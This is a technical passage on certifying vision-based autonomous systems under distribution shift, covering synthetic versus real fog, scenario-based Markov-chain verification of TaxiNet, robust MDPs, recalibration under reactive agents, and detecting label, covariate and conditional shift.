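A certificate based on simulated fog applies to real fog only if the detector makes similar errors in both. The evidence for this similarity varies widely between conditions.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares many models that were trained on clear images to label every pixel of a street scene. It measures each model's accuracy on artificially corrupted images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions, then correlates the two across models.

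| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but the average is of little help for a contract about fog. A correlation of 0.35 means that accuracy in synthetic fog explains only about 12% of the variance in models' accuracy in real fog, and synthetic frost was a better predictor. Even a high correlation would not be enough, because models can rank similarly in synthetic and real fog while their error rates differ.

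The fog study based on Koschmieder's law used a more physical simulation, but training on its simulated fog did not improve detection in real fog. Detectors trained on clear images lost accuracy noticeably in simulated fog. On 1,140 real foggy images, however, they scored 0.065 on a standard accuracy measure, slightly above detectors trained on simulated fog of one density (0.063) or several (0.059). All the scores are low, partly because the real images also came from a different region and camera. People judged the new fog more realistic than an older simulation in 93% of 440 comparisons, but detectors trained on the two simulations were statistically indistinguishable after further training on real fog.

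Simulated darkness has better support, provided the simulation includes sensor noise. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) darkened raw images of well-lit pedestrians to match real pedestrians in low light. With a physical noise model, a detector's performance on the synthetic and real images was statistically indistinguishable, although a stricter accuracy measure showed a difference. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) simulates a camera that counts single photons. In scenes without occlusion, a pixel-labelling score was 94.2% in simulation and 93.1% in reality at 5 lux, and 91.0% and 88.5% at 0.5 lux, so the gap more than doubled in the dimmer light. When the simulation left out the false counts the sensor registers in darkness, accuracy on real data fell to 85.9%, 62.5% and 32.8% at three successively lower light levels.

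Generative image editors produce more convincing weather than rule-based ones, but they can break the assumption that labels stay fixed. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear photographs and had three vision-language models judge the results. The judges accepted 94.8% of images from the best generative editor and 26.3% from the best rule-based one. When they rejected a rule-based image, it was almost always because it looked artificial. For two of the three best generative editors, most rejections were solely because the editor had changed the scene's content. If an editor removes a pedestrian but the label remains, a detector that correctly finds nobody there is marked wrong. An editor can also make a faint pedestrian clearer, so that the detector finds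 someone it would miss in real conditions. Ruck and colleagues did not compare a detector's errors on edited and real images.

The value of θ can be ambiguous. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) tests whether a drone can recognise a person's left and right signals in two kinds of simulated fog. With the colour camera, accuracy was 28% in patchy fog made of particles. In uniform fog it was 43% at 10 m visibility and 11% at 5 m. A single density cannot describe both kinds of fog. The studies also define visibility differently. The drone study uses the distance at which 2% of the light arrives, and the fog study above uses 5%, so the same visibility means fog about 30% denser in the drone study.

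Real conditions can also occur together. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection for aerial rescue, applies one corruption at a time but notes that a flood at night involves several. Its severity levels are based on physical quantities but do not match field measurements. The driving dataset *FogDrive* (2026) has three calibrated fog densities, but its documentation advises checking results against real measurements before applying them to real fog.

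Such checks need a lot of real data. If the real miss rate exceeds the simulated one by at most g at every density, adding g to the fog bound makes it valid for real fog. Suppose the manufacturer records 200 encounters in real fog of density 1 and the detector misses 24 pedestrians, exactly the 12% measured in simulation. At 95% confidence, the manufacturer can conclude only that the real rate is below 16.5%, so g must be at least 4.5 percentage points at that density.

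## Structured shift models in closed-loop safety analysis

The bounds so far apply to one image or one encounter. A car's camera takes many images a second, and each detection affects how the car moves and therefore what the camera records next. A safety proof for such a closed loop bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state, such as a collision, within a set number of steps, called the horizon.

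That chance can be very different from the component's error rate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) analyses an aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, assigns the plane's heading to one of three ranges and is right 91.25% of the time in bright images. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 97% chance of misjudging the heading at least once in 40 steps. Yet the chance that the plane strays too far from the line during 40 steps in bright conditions is at most 3.0%, because the controller can usually correct a mistake at the next step. A system-level proof must therefore account for which errors occur in which states and how the controller responds to them.

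### One Markov chain per lighting condition

Engineers know the controller and the dynamics, so they can write both as functions. The camera and the network enter the proof only as statistics. Watson and colleagues collect these separately for each condition e, here bright or dark:

1. They divide the plane's distance from the line into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. Anything more than 8 m or 35° off the line is an error state, and the plane never leaves it.
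2. They count the network's estimates y for each true state s in a confusion matrix, and divide each row by its total to get the probabilities α_e(y | s).
3. They combine these probabilities with the controller g and the dynamics f. The chance of moving from s to s′ in one step is

P_e(s, s′) = Σ_y α_e(y | s) · 1{f(s, g(y)) = s′}.

The result is a Markov chain, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The structural assumption is that lighting changes only the confusion matrix. Two further assumptions are that errors at successive steps are independent, given the state and the lighting, and that the measured frequencies are exact.

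TaxiNet's heading accuracy drops to 53.87% in dark images, and its errors begin to favour one side. When the plane was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct state for 499 dark images but reported that the plane was turned to one side for 621. This bias pushes the plane in the same direction at each step, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

### Scenario summaries

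A scenario is a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps, H. Raising the matrix P_e to the power H gives the scenario's summary (A, b). For a plane that starts in state s, b(s) is the chance of an error during the scenario, and A(s, s′) is the chance of finishing in s′ without an error. If x is the distribution of the starting state, the chance of an error is x·b.

Two scenarios in a row have the summary

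(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving it and then failing in the second, which starts in the state where the first ended. In an example from the paper, the failure probability b is 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. A scenario that starts in state 1 ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. The probability of failing in either of two consecutive scenarios, starting from state 1, is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

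Each TaxiNet scenario lasts 20 steps. A linear program finds the worst starting distribution within a stated set. In the table, the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting in the named position.

| Lighting, first and second 20 steps | Starts centred and straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
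| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix for all the images, as earlier work did. From a centred start, it gives 30.7%, which is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the figure for a dark one. With the separate figures, an airport could allow the system by day and forbid it at night, but with only the pooled figure it would probably forbid the system altogether.

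The second case study is a simulated model race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straights, and the car always has access to the current one. From a good starting position, the worst-case chance of a crash or a timeout is 0% over four straights, 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. For a right turn, two straights and a left turn, it is 51.4%, although this track has only one left turn. The car's state on entering a turn evidently matters a great deal, and a single error rate per segment would not capture this.

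On a laptop, computing the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the race car. After that, computing all the fixed-sequence figures took less than 0.2 seconds in total.

### Unknown sequences of conditions

An engineer often cannot predict the order of conditions or how many there will be. The acceleration rule of Watson and colleagues covers every order at once:

1. Choose a limit ε, and consider all starting distributions from which every scenario has an error chance of at most ε.
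2. Check with a solver that the survivors of any scenario again have a distribution in this set. If they do not, try a larger ε.
3. If the check succeeds, any sequence of k scenarios that starts in the set has an error chance of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In the two-state example, the set can be defined by directly limiting the starting distribution so that neither state has a probability above 70%. A run then fails with a probability of at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%, and the distribution among the survivors also stays within the 70% limit. Watson and colleagues print 15%, which is too low for a 70–30 start. Applying the 17% bound to each run gives a failure probability of at most 31.1% over two runs, compared with an exact worst case of 30.1%.

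For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the check succeeded at ε = 30.6%. The bound is 52% for two periods, 84% for five and 97% for ten. (It can be below the 55.1% in the table because it allows fewer starting distributions.) If every period is bright, ε can be 1%, and the bound for ten periods is 9.6%. For the race car on arbitrary tracks, the smallest workable ε was 74%, so the bound for two segments is 93%. Excluding left turns reduced ε to 13%. On straights alone ε was zero, so the bound is zero for a track of any length.

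### How long does a condition last?

Using the pooled TaxiNet model is equivalent to assuming that lighting conditions change at random at every step. Real lighting conditions usually last longer than one step, and how long they last affects the risk even if the average mix of conditions stays the same.

Suppose the car in the running example has ten encounters per trip. If the weather is redrawn before each encounter, every encounter has the average miss rate of 2%, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%. If the weather instead stays the same for the whole trip, the chance is 9.6% on a clear trip, 33.5% on a night trip and 72% on a foggy one. The average over trips is 0.8 × 9.6% + 0.15 × 33.5% + 0.05 × 72% = 16.3%.

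| | At least one miss in ten | Three or more misses in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Condition redrawn at every encounter | 18.3% | 0.09% |
| One condition per trip, average | 16.3% | 0.65% |
| One condition per trip, foggy trip | 72% | 10.9% |

The expected number of misses is 0.2 per trip in both models. Long-lasting conditions concentrate the misses in fewer trips, which slightly lowers the chance of at least one miss but makes three or more misses over seven times as likely. Redrawing the weather instead of letting it persist therefore slightly overestimates the risk if a single miss is dangerous, and greatly underestimates it if only repeated misses are dangerous.

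A shift model has to specify this timescale. The standard tool for such problems is the robust Markov decision process, a Markov chain with a choice of actions, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. An imaginary adversary called nature picks the worst ones. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where nature chooses once, from dynamic uncertainty, where it chooses again each time the system visits a state. A system can have both. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021), a drone flies in weather that differs from day to day, and the wind also changes during the day.

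*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst case if the set lets nature choose separately for every state and action, at least for the long-run objectives it covers. In the running example, if nature may choose any condition, it chooses fog at all ten encounters under either kind of uncertainty, and the bound is 72%. The choice between static and dynamic uncertainty matters when the bound depends on how often each condition occurs, or when different conditions are worst in different places. A model with dynamic uncertainty might combine dense fog at one crossing with low sun at the next, a few seconds later.

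If an environment parameter such as wind strength stays fixed during each deployment, the guarantee can separate ordinary deployments from bad ones. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) certify a level of performance together with the probability of drawing an environment in which performance falls below it. Here, the detector's guarantee would be that on 95% of trips the chance of a miss is at most 33.5%. This is more informative than the 16.3% average and less severe than the 72% worst case. But the method estimates the share of bad environments from a sample, and a change of climate would alter that share, as in the hard winter, when 15% of trips are foggy instead of 5%.

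### Small allowances add up

Suppose the engineer allows for unmodelled shift with a total variation ball of radius ρ at every step. If each step ends in an unsafe state with probability p under the nominal model, the bound over T steps is

1 − (1 − p − ρ)^T,

which is roughly T(p + ρ) while that product is small. Take a car with a backup sensor, whose chance of an unsafe state is one in a million per image. At ten images a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps and a total risk of 0.6%. An allowance of ρ = 0.1% per step raises the bound to 99.8%. To add no more than one percentage point over the drive, ρ would have to be below about 1.7 in a million. Showing that even one kind of event is that rare, at 95% confidence, takes about 1.8 million independent images in which it never happens.

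In the hard winter, the result depends heavily on whether the ball applies to each encounter or to the whole trip. With one condition per trip, the true chance of at least one miss in ten encounters that winter is 24.9%. The first column of the table shows the results of applying a separate ball at each encounter, using the radii from the first section. The second column shows the results of applying a single ball of the same radius to the distribution of whole trips.

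| Ball | Afresh at every encounter | Once per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 65% | 37% |
| KL | 72% | 37% |
| Total variation | 92% | 36% |

The second column is valid because the weather changes only between trips, so the mix of trips shifts no more than the mix of weather does. If the weather also changed within a trip, the distribution of whole trips could be further from the nominal one, and the ball would need a larger radius.

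Methods often apply a separate ambiguity set at every state because this makes the computation easy. As *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes, nature can then minimise the reward at each state and action independently. Restricting nature's choices makes the result less conservative but the problem harder to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a compromise that lets the transition probabilities deviate from the nominal model in at most K states. The solver then only has to track how many deviations nature has used. If each encounter counts as a state and at most two of the ten may deviate, the 92% in the table becomes 48%. Such a limit suits brief, isolated disturbances, but fog that lasts for the whole trip would exceed it.

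Allowances for sampling error also accumulate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces each entry of the confusion matrix with a confidence interval and uses a model checker to find the worst-case values within those intervals. In a simulated navigation task, this method certified a success probability of at least 58%, while all 1,000 test runs in the same environment succeeded. Part of the gap comes from dividing space into tiles. In a related test, reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the certified probability from 3.6% to 69.5%. Requiring higher confidence widens the intervals and lowers the certified probability.

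The 99.8% above assumes that a single displaced outcome is enough to cause an accident. If an accident takes three wrong detections in a row, and each has a probability of at most 0.1% regardless of earlier detections, the bound over 6,000 steps is 6,000 × 0.001³, or about 0.0006%. This bound does not hold when errors persist. Suppose a smeared lens blinds the detector for the whole drive on 0.1% of drives. The average error rate per image is still 0.1%, but the risk of an accident is at least 0.1%, more than 150 times the bound.

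### When the controller causes the shift

A new controller can change the distribution even if the weather stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians closer than 30 m and 5% of those further away. Under the old controller, a quarter of encounters are beyond 30 m, so the miss rate is 2%. A more cautious controller that stays further from pedestrians might raise that share to three quarters, which would increase the miss rate to 4%.

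The scenario method can handle this kind of shift because its confusion matrix has a row for each state. The engineer puts the new controller into the formula for P_e and recomputes the chain with the same matrix. This works only if the test images include the states that the new controller visits and if the network's errors depend only on state and lighting. It also requires known dynamics, but pedestrians and other drivers may react to the new controller in unknown ways.

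Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study such reactions. Their car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety radius around it, which conformal prediction sets from recorded errors. A new radius changes how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrian walks and so makes the recorded errors out of date. Their method works in rounds:

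1. Start with a radius r large enough to be safe, plan a route, and drive it many times.
2. Compute the radius q that conformal prediction gives for the new recordings.
3. Before changing the route, enlarge q by β times the largest change in the control inputs, and plan with the result.

The constant β, derived from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the controls. The correction is thus an ∞-Wasserstein ball whose radius follows from a known cause, the change of plan. However, β grows with the horizon. The growth is at most quadratic if differences in position neither grow nor shrink by themselves from one step to the next, and exponential if those differences grow.

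Step 3 is circular because the new plan depends on the new radius. Let r be the current radius. If the plan changes by at most L per unit of radius and κ = βL is below 1, then for q ≤ r the smallest safe new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a study with six simulated quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 m and the first recordings gave q = 1.31 m. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after five rounds the radius was about 1 m.

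In the car and pedestrian simulation, the corrected method met the 90% target for coverage of the pedestrian's path throughout, while its radius shrank to 0.78. When the car recalibrated without the correction, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. Coverage also collapsed when the car calibrated only once, because the radius of 0.54 did not account for the pedestrian's reactions. No such collapse occurred with the quadcopters. The other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions around similar aircraft, so their behaviour barely changed and every method remained safe.

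The safety guarantee needs κ < 1, but the proof that the radius converges needs κ < 1/3, which the quadcopter study did not satisfy. The chance of failure also accumulates across rounds. Each round's guarantee may fail with a probability of 5%, so over 20 rounds these probabilities add up to 100%, and a simple sum gives no assurance that every guarantee held.

Binny and Dixit (*Who Moved My Distribution?*, 2025) also recalibrate in rounds, but look for a fixed point at which the controller and the other vehicles' behaviour stop changing each other. They prove convergence if a change in the distribution leads to a smaller change in the next round, after the safety margins are updated and the other vehicles react to them. The table gives the share of predictions that fell outside their safety margin and the share of trips that reached the goal in time without a collision.

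| Method | Two vehicles: outside margin (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: outside margin (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate in rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same one-off calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore cannot assume that ignoring the reactions is conservative. Recalibration alone slightly exceeded the limit with three vehicles, and when Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, the margins began to change again, so the fixed point was unstable. Their guarantee also applies only once the process has settled. In the two-vehicle runs with recalibration alone, the collision rate was 0% after the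 first round, 6.5% after the second and 0.5% after the fourth.

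## What is lost when the real shift breaks the structure

Every structured certificate relies on something staying fixed, such as the distribution of labels given the image, the distribution of images given the label, or the miss rate within each kind of weather. If that changes, the real target distribution Q lies outside the ambiguity set. The certificate may then be slightly wrong or worthless, depending on how far outside Q lies.

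### How far the failure rate can exceed the certificate

Let C be the certified worst-case failure rate over a structured set, and suppose that some member Q′ of the set lies within total variation distance η of Q. The additive rule for total variation balls, applied around Q′ instead of P, then gives

Q(failure) ≤ Q′(failure) + η ≤ C + η.

A violation that affects 1% of encounters adds at most one percentage point to the failure rate, whichever assumption it breaks.

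Unfortunately, engineers seldom know η. If they cannot limit it, the bound is 100%, however low C was.

The distance also depends on what one measures. A street in fog never produces the same pixels as a street in clear air, so the distance between the two image distributions may be close to 1. But whether a detector fails depends only on the true label and the detector's output, and on that pair the distance can be far smaller. For a covariate-shift certificate with the right density ratio, the only possible error is a conditional shift, meaning a change in the distribution of Y given X. The distance is then the average change in the label distribution over target images:

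η = E_Q[TV(Q(Y | X), P(Y | X))].

The grey upright shapes in fog were pedestrians 10% of the time on motorways and 40% of the time in northern towns, so the label distribution on these images changes by 0.3. If they make up 2% of the target, η is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the failure rate can exceed the certificate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Fog that passes for an emptier street

The presence detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of the frames that contain one and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty frames. Suppose the car moves to a city where pedestrians appear in 20% of frames, and fog raises the miss rate to 30%. The share of frames with an alarm is

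0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 1% = 14.8%.

An engineer who assumes label shift still uses the old miss rate, and so infers a prevalence of (0.148 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 14.7%.

| | Label-shift correction | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Prevalence of pedestrians | 14.7% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate | 1.6% | 6.8% |

The reported error rate is less than a quarter of the true rate. Even the conservative 5% bound, which holds for every prevalence under label shift, is too low.

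The correction counts the additional missed pedestrians as absent, so the reported error rate falls as the fog thickens. At a miss rate of 75%, the alarm rate is 5.8%, the inferred prevalence is 5.1% and the reported error rate is 1.2%, while the true error rate is 15.8%.

Trying a different structural assumption does not expose the problem. When the miss rate is 30%, the covariate-shift calculation that takes the alarm as its input gives an error rate of 1.8%, close to the 1.6% from label shift. Both figures rely on the old miss rate, so their agreement could falsely reassure an engineer.

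The slack bound holds here. The nearest label-shift distribution over true label and output has a prevalence of 20% and the old miss rate, which gives an error rate of 1.8%. The additional misses make up 0.2 × 25% = 5% of all frames, so η is 0.05 and the bound is 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%, which equals the true error rate. But the engineer would need to know the true prevalence and the miss rate in fog to compute this η, and knowing them would make the bound unnecessary.

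### Snow that the test data lack

The running example's 5.0% certificate for the northern country covers a mix of clear weather, night and fog. Suppose that 5% of encounters there are in snow, which the test data lack, and that the other 95% follow the certified mix. Nothing in the test data limits the miss rate in snow, so the overall rate can be as high as

0.95 × 5.0% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%.

This is slightly below the 10.0% from the additive rule because the snow also displaces some encounters that the detector would have missed anyway. A total variation ball around P would need a radius of 0.61 to contain the same target and would certify 63%, so the weakened structured certificate is still much better here.

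In this case the engineer can estimate the violation, because people can recognise snow in unlabelled images. If 50 of 1,000 target images show snow, its share is below 6.3% at 95% confidence, and the bound becomes 11.0%. A modest test in snow would lower the bound considerably. If 30 of 100 snowy encounters are misses, the miss rate in snow is below about 38%, and the overall bound is 6.7% if snow makes up exactly 5% of encounters. The test can be small because a rare condition has little weight in the total.

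### How often the assumptions fail in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the damage in real shifts comes from conditional shift. They used five tabular datasets, built from US census records and from traffic and taxi data. In 169 pairs of a source and a target, such as California and Puerto Rico, a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs. (Their introduction puts the share at 80%.)

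The table shows the settings examined most closely. The last column gives R², the share of variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
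| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

They had to simulate the last shift, by resampling Californians by age, because nearly all the natural shifts they considered were mainly conditional. The R² column matters when choosing between models. When the inputs shift, a model that does better on the source usually does better on the target too, but this relationship weakens or disappears under conditional shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) does find a strong linear trend on its own tabular tasks, so the result depends on the choice of datasets.

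The 87.2% covers only harmful shifts, so it excludes changes in the inputs that leave accuracy almost intact. Liu and colleagues also found little conditional shift on five widely used demographic benchmarks. A model trained on the largest group was nearly as accurate on the smallest group as the best model for that group.

#### Dividing the loss

Liu and colleagues separate the two causes with a decomposition method called DISDE. It compares source and target on a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which favours inputs that are common in both. In the northern country example, if half of the fog is dense, as before, the miss rate in fog rises from 12% to 19.5% and the overall rate rises to 6.5%. The shared distribution is 50% clear, 37.5% night and 12.5% fog.

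1. Moving from the nominal mix to the shared mix, with the old miss rates, raises the overall rate from 2.0% to 3.5%.
2. Switching to the new miss rates on the shared mix raises it to 4.4%.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the northern mix, with the new miss rates, raises it to 6.5%.

Step 2, the conditional shift, accounts for 0.9 points of the 4.5-point increase, or 21%. But the reweighted certificate of 5.0% is too low by 1.5 points, a third of the increase, because fog is more common in the north than in the shared mix. The error in the certificate can therefore be larger than the conditional shift's share in such a decomposition.

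If the engineer had recorded the fog's density, the whole increase would count as covariate shift. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain much of what they found. Income, for example, depends on local economic conditions that the census records leave out.

Collecting more variables does not always help, though. An ordinary policy change can violate the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift at the same time. In the laboratory-test example of Thams and colleagues, where the test order is one of the model's inputs, 73% of tested patients are sick. Suppose a new policy adds 1 to the log-odds of testing for everyone, while patients' health stays the same. Doctors then test 88% of the sick instead of 73%, and 50% of the healthy instead of 27%, so only 64% of tested patients are sick. Both the distribution of Y given X and the distribution of X given Y have changed.

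#### Later evidence

An August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shift is still the most prevalent kind. Robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its settings mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. These results suggest that the sets in common use poorly match the shifts that occur. They do not show that bounds over those sets are wrong, because they concern only training.

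Causal methods try to avoid conditional shift by choosing inputs that directly cause the outcome, on the theory that the outcome's distribution given its direct causes stays the same everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no benefit from this on the tabular datasets it examined, and concluded that such data are unlikely to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

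### Images and driving

Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be rarer in vision because people label images by looking at them, so the pixels usually contain enough to determine the label unless the labelling is poor. This is plausible for a photograph of a cat, but less so for a pedestrian in fog, where the reference label may come from a laser scanner or from a later frame in which the pedestrian is closer. Even where the image does determine the label, assuming covariate shift with an unknown density ratio does not lower the worst case.

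Overlap and label shift are the assumptions more likely to fail on images. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases rather than counts like those of Liu and colleagues. In the street photographs from Singapore and Boston, label-shift weights left coverage below target even when the class frequencies were exactly right. Hospitals differ in their scanners and imaging protocols as well as in disease prevalence, so image appearance and prevalence tend to shift together.

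Researchers call this combination, in which the class frequencies change a lot and the appearance of each class changes a little, relaxed label shift. Many domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target data to adjust a model, fail when the frequencies change. An effective remedy is to rebalance the training data by predicted class in each round, then correct the final classifier for the estimated target frequencies. This often adds 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the frequencies change a lot, and lowers accuracy by less than half a point when they stay the same. So label-shift corrections can be useful even when their assumption is only roughly true. But higher average accuracy is a much weaker requirement than a valid bound, and in the fog example the same kind of correction understates the error rate by a factor of four.

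### What unlabelled images can reveal

Missing overlap is the easiest violation to find. If 5% of target encounters are in snow, a random sample of 59 target images has a 95% chance of including at least one with snow. Someone must still notice that the snow is new, or a program must compare the source and target images. The program might easily detect a new camera sensor that a person would miss.

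Label shift is harder to check with unlabelled data. For the presence detector, every alarm rate between 1% and 95% is consistent with some prevalence, so the fog case easily passes this check.

A finer output gives a stricter test. Suppose the detector distinguishes strong from weak alarms. In the nominal data, it gives a strong alarm for 80% of pedestrians and a weak one for 15%. For empty frames, the rates are 0.2% and 0.8%. In fog, it gives a strong alarm for only 30% of pedestrians and a weak one for 40%.

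| Output | Label shift with 14.7% prevalence | Observed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| Weak alarm | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| No alarm | 85.2% | 85.2% |

The total number of alarms is right, but their strength is wrong, and no other prevalence fits both rows. A thousand unlabelled frames are more than enough to show the error in strength.

#### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

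Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built this kind of comparison into a procedure that needs no target labels:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on reference and target images. Separately, compare the images' features, which come from a network trained without any labels.
2. If either comparison shows a significant difference, estimate the target prevalence under the label-shift assumption.
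3. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence, and compare the features again. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, the appearance of the images has changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a mixed shift, and otherwise a covariate shift.

(Their definition of prevalence shift holds Y given X fixed, but the estimate in step 2 needs X given Y to be fixed.)

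Tests of the procedure used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts created by resampling the images by diagnosis, scanner, sex or source. Each figure is an average over 200 repetitions per setting. With 1,000 target images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms, it identified 89% of the shifts caused by a change of scanner or source.

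Both comparisons, of the classifier's outputs and of the features, were necessary. Comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected only 25% of the scanner changes, while most feature comparisons detected at least 80%. For prevalence shifts, comparing outputs worked better than comparing features.

Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, as happens in the fog example. Their procedure would probably catch that case, since foggy images would still look different after step 3. But it would not give the correct error rate, because the prevalence estimate from step 2 would still be wrong. With enough images, the procedure also flags changes that do not hurt the model's performance.

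#### Violations that leave no trace

Now suppose the air is clear, but tall parked vans hide 27% of the pedestrians, and these hidden pedestrians are about to step into the road. The frames containing them look like ordinary empty ones, and the rest look as they did before. The miss rate is again 30%. The images have exactly the distribution that label shift would produce at a prevalence of 14.7%, but the true prevalence is 20% and the error rate is 6.8%. No test on unlabelled images can detect the difference, whatever features it uses and however many images it has.

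The same argument applies to any conditional shift. If two cities produce the same distribution of images but different labels, every test on unlabelled images gives the same results in both. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise explains that changes in the inputs can be detected without labels, but detecting conditional shift requires labels, and estimating the loss of performance without them requires further assumptions. These are usually the structural assumptions that the engineer wanted to check.

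| Assumption | What unlabelled target data can show | What needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | New kinds of image, and roughly how common they are | The failure rate on them |
| Label shift | Outputs or features that no mix of the old classes explains | A change in appearance that imitates a change in prevalence |
| Covariate shift | Which inputs have become more common | Any change in Y given X |
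| Fixed miss rate in each condition | The share of each condition | The miss rate in each condition |

### What a few labels add

Standard tests compare two samples from whole distributions, so they cannot test a conditional distribution directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing the joint distribution of inputs and labels for conditional shift. In the fog example, the prevalence really has changed, so the label-shift test gives a positive result and the engineer never reaches the test for conditional shift. For that case, the paper also describes a better check, testing separately whether the inputs within each class have changed.

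For the presence detector, this check takes few labels. Suppose someone labels 100 randomly chosen frames and finds 20 pedestrians, six of whom the detector missed. At the old miss rate, we would expect one miss, and six or more would occur only about three times in 10,000. The frames must be chosen at random because a sample of only the frames with alarms would contain none of the missed pedestrians.

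Confirming that an assumption still holds takes far more data than refuting it. If the detector had missed one of the 20 pedestrians, as expected, the engineer could have concluded only that the miss rate was below about 22%. Anyone with enough labels to confirm that nothing has changed could measure the target failure rate directly, without the structural assumption. The assumption is therefore most useful when there are too few labels to check it fully.

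Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the target helps a good deal, and they suggest a way to decide where to collect more. They weight the source and target data towards the shared distribution of inputs and train one model on each. A shallow decision tree then finds the inputs on which the two models disagree most. For income prediction in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college graduates in business and educational jobs. For a detector, it might identify fog in towns, and a test team could start collecting data there.

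### Validating a closed-loop model in a new environment

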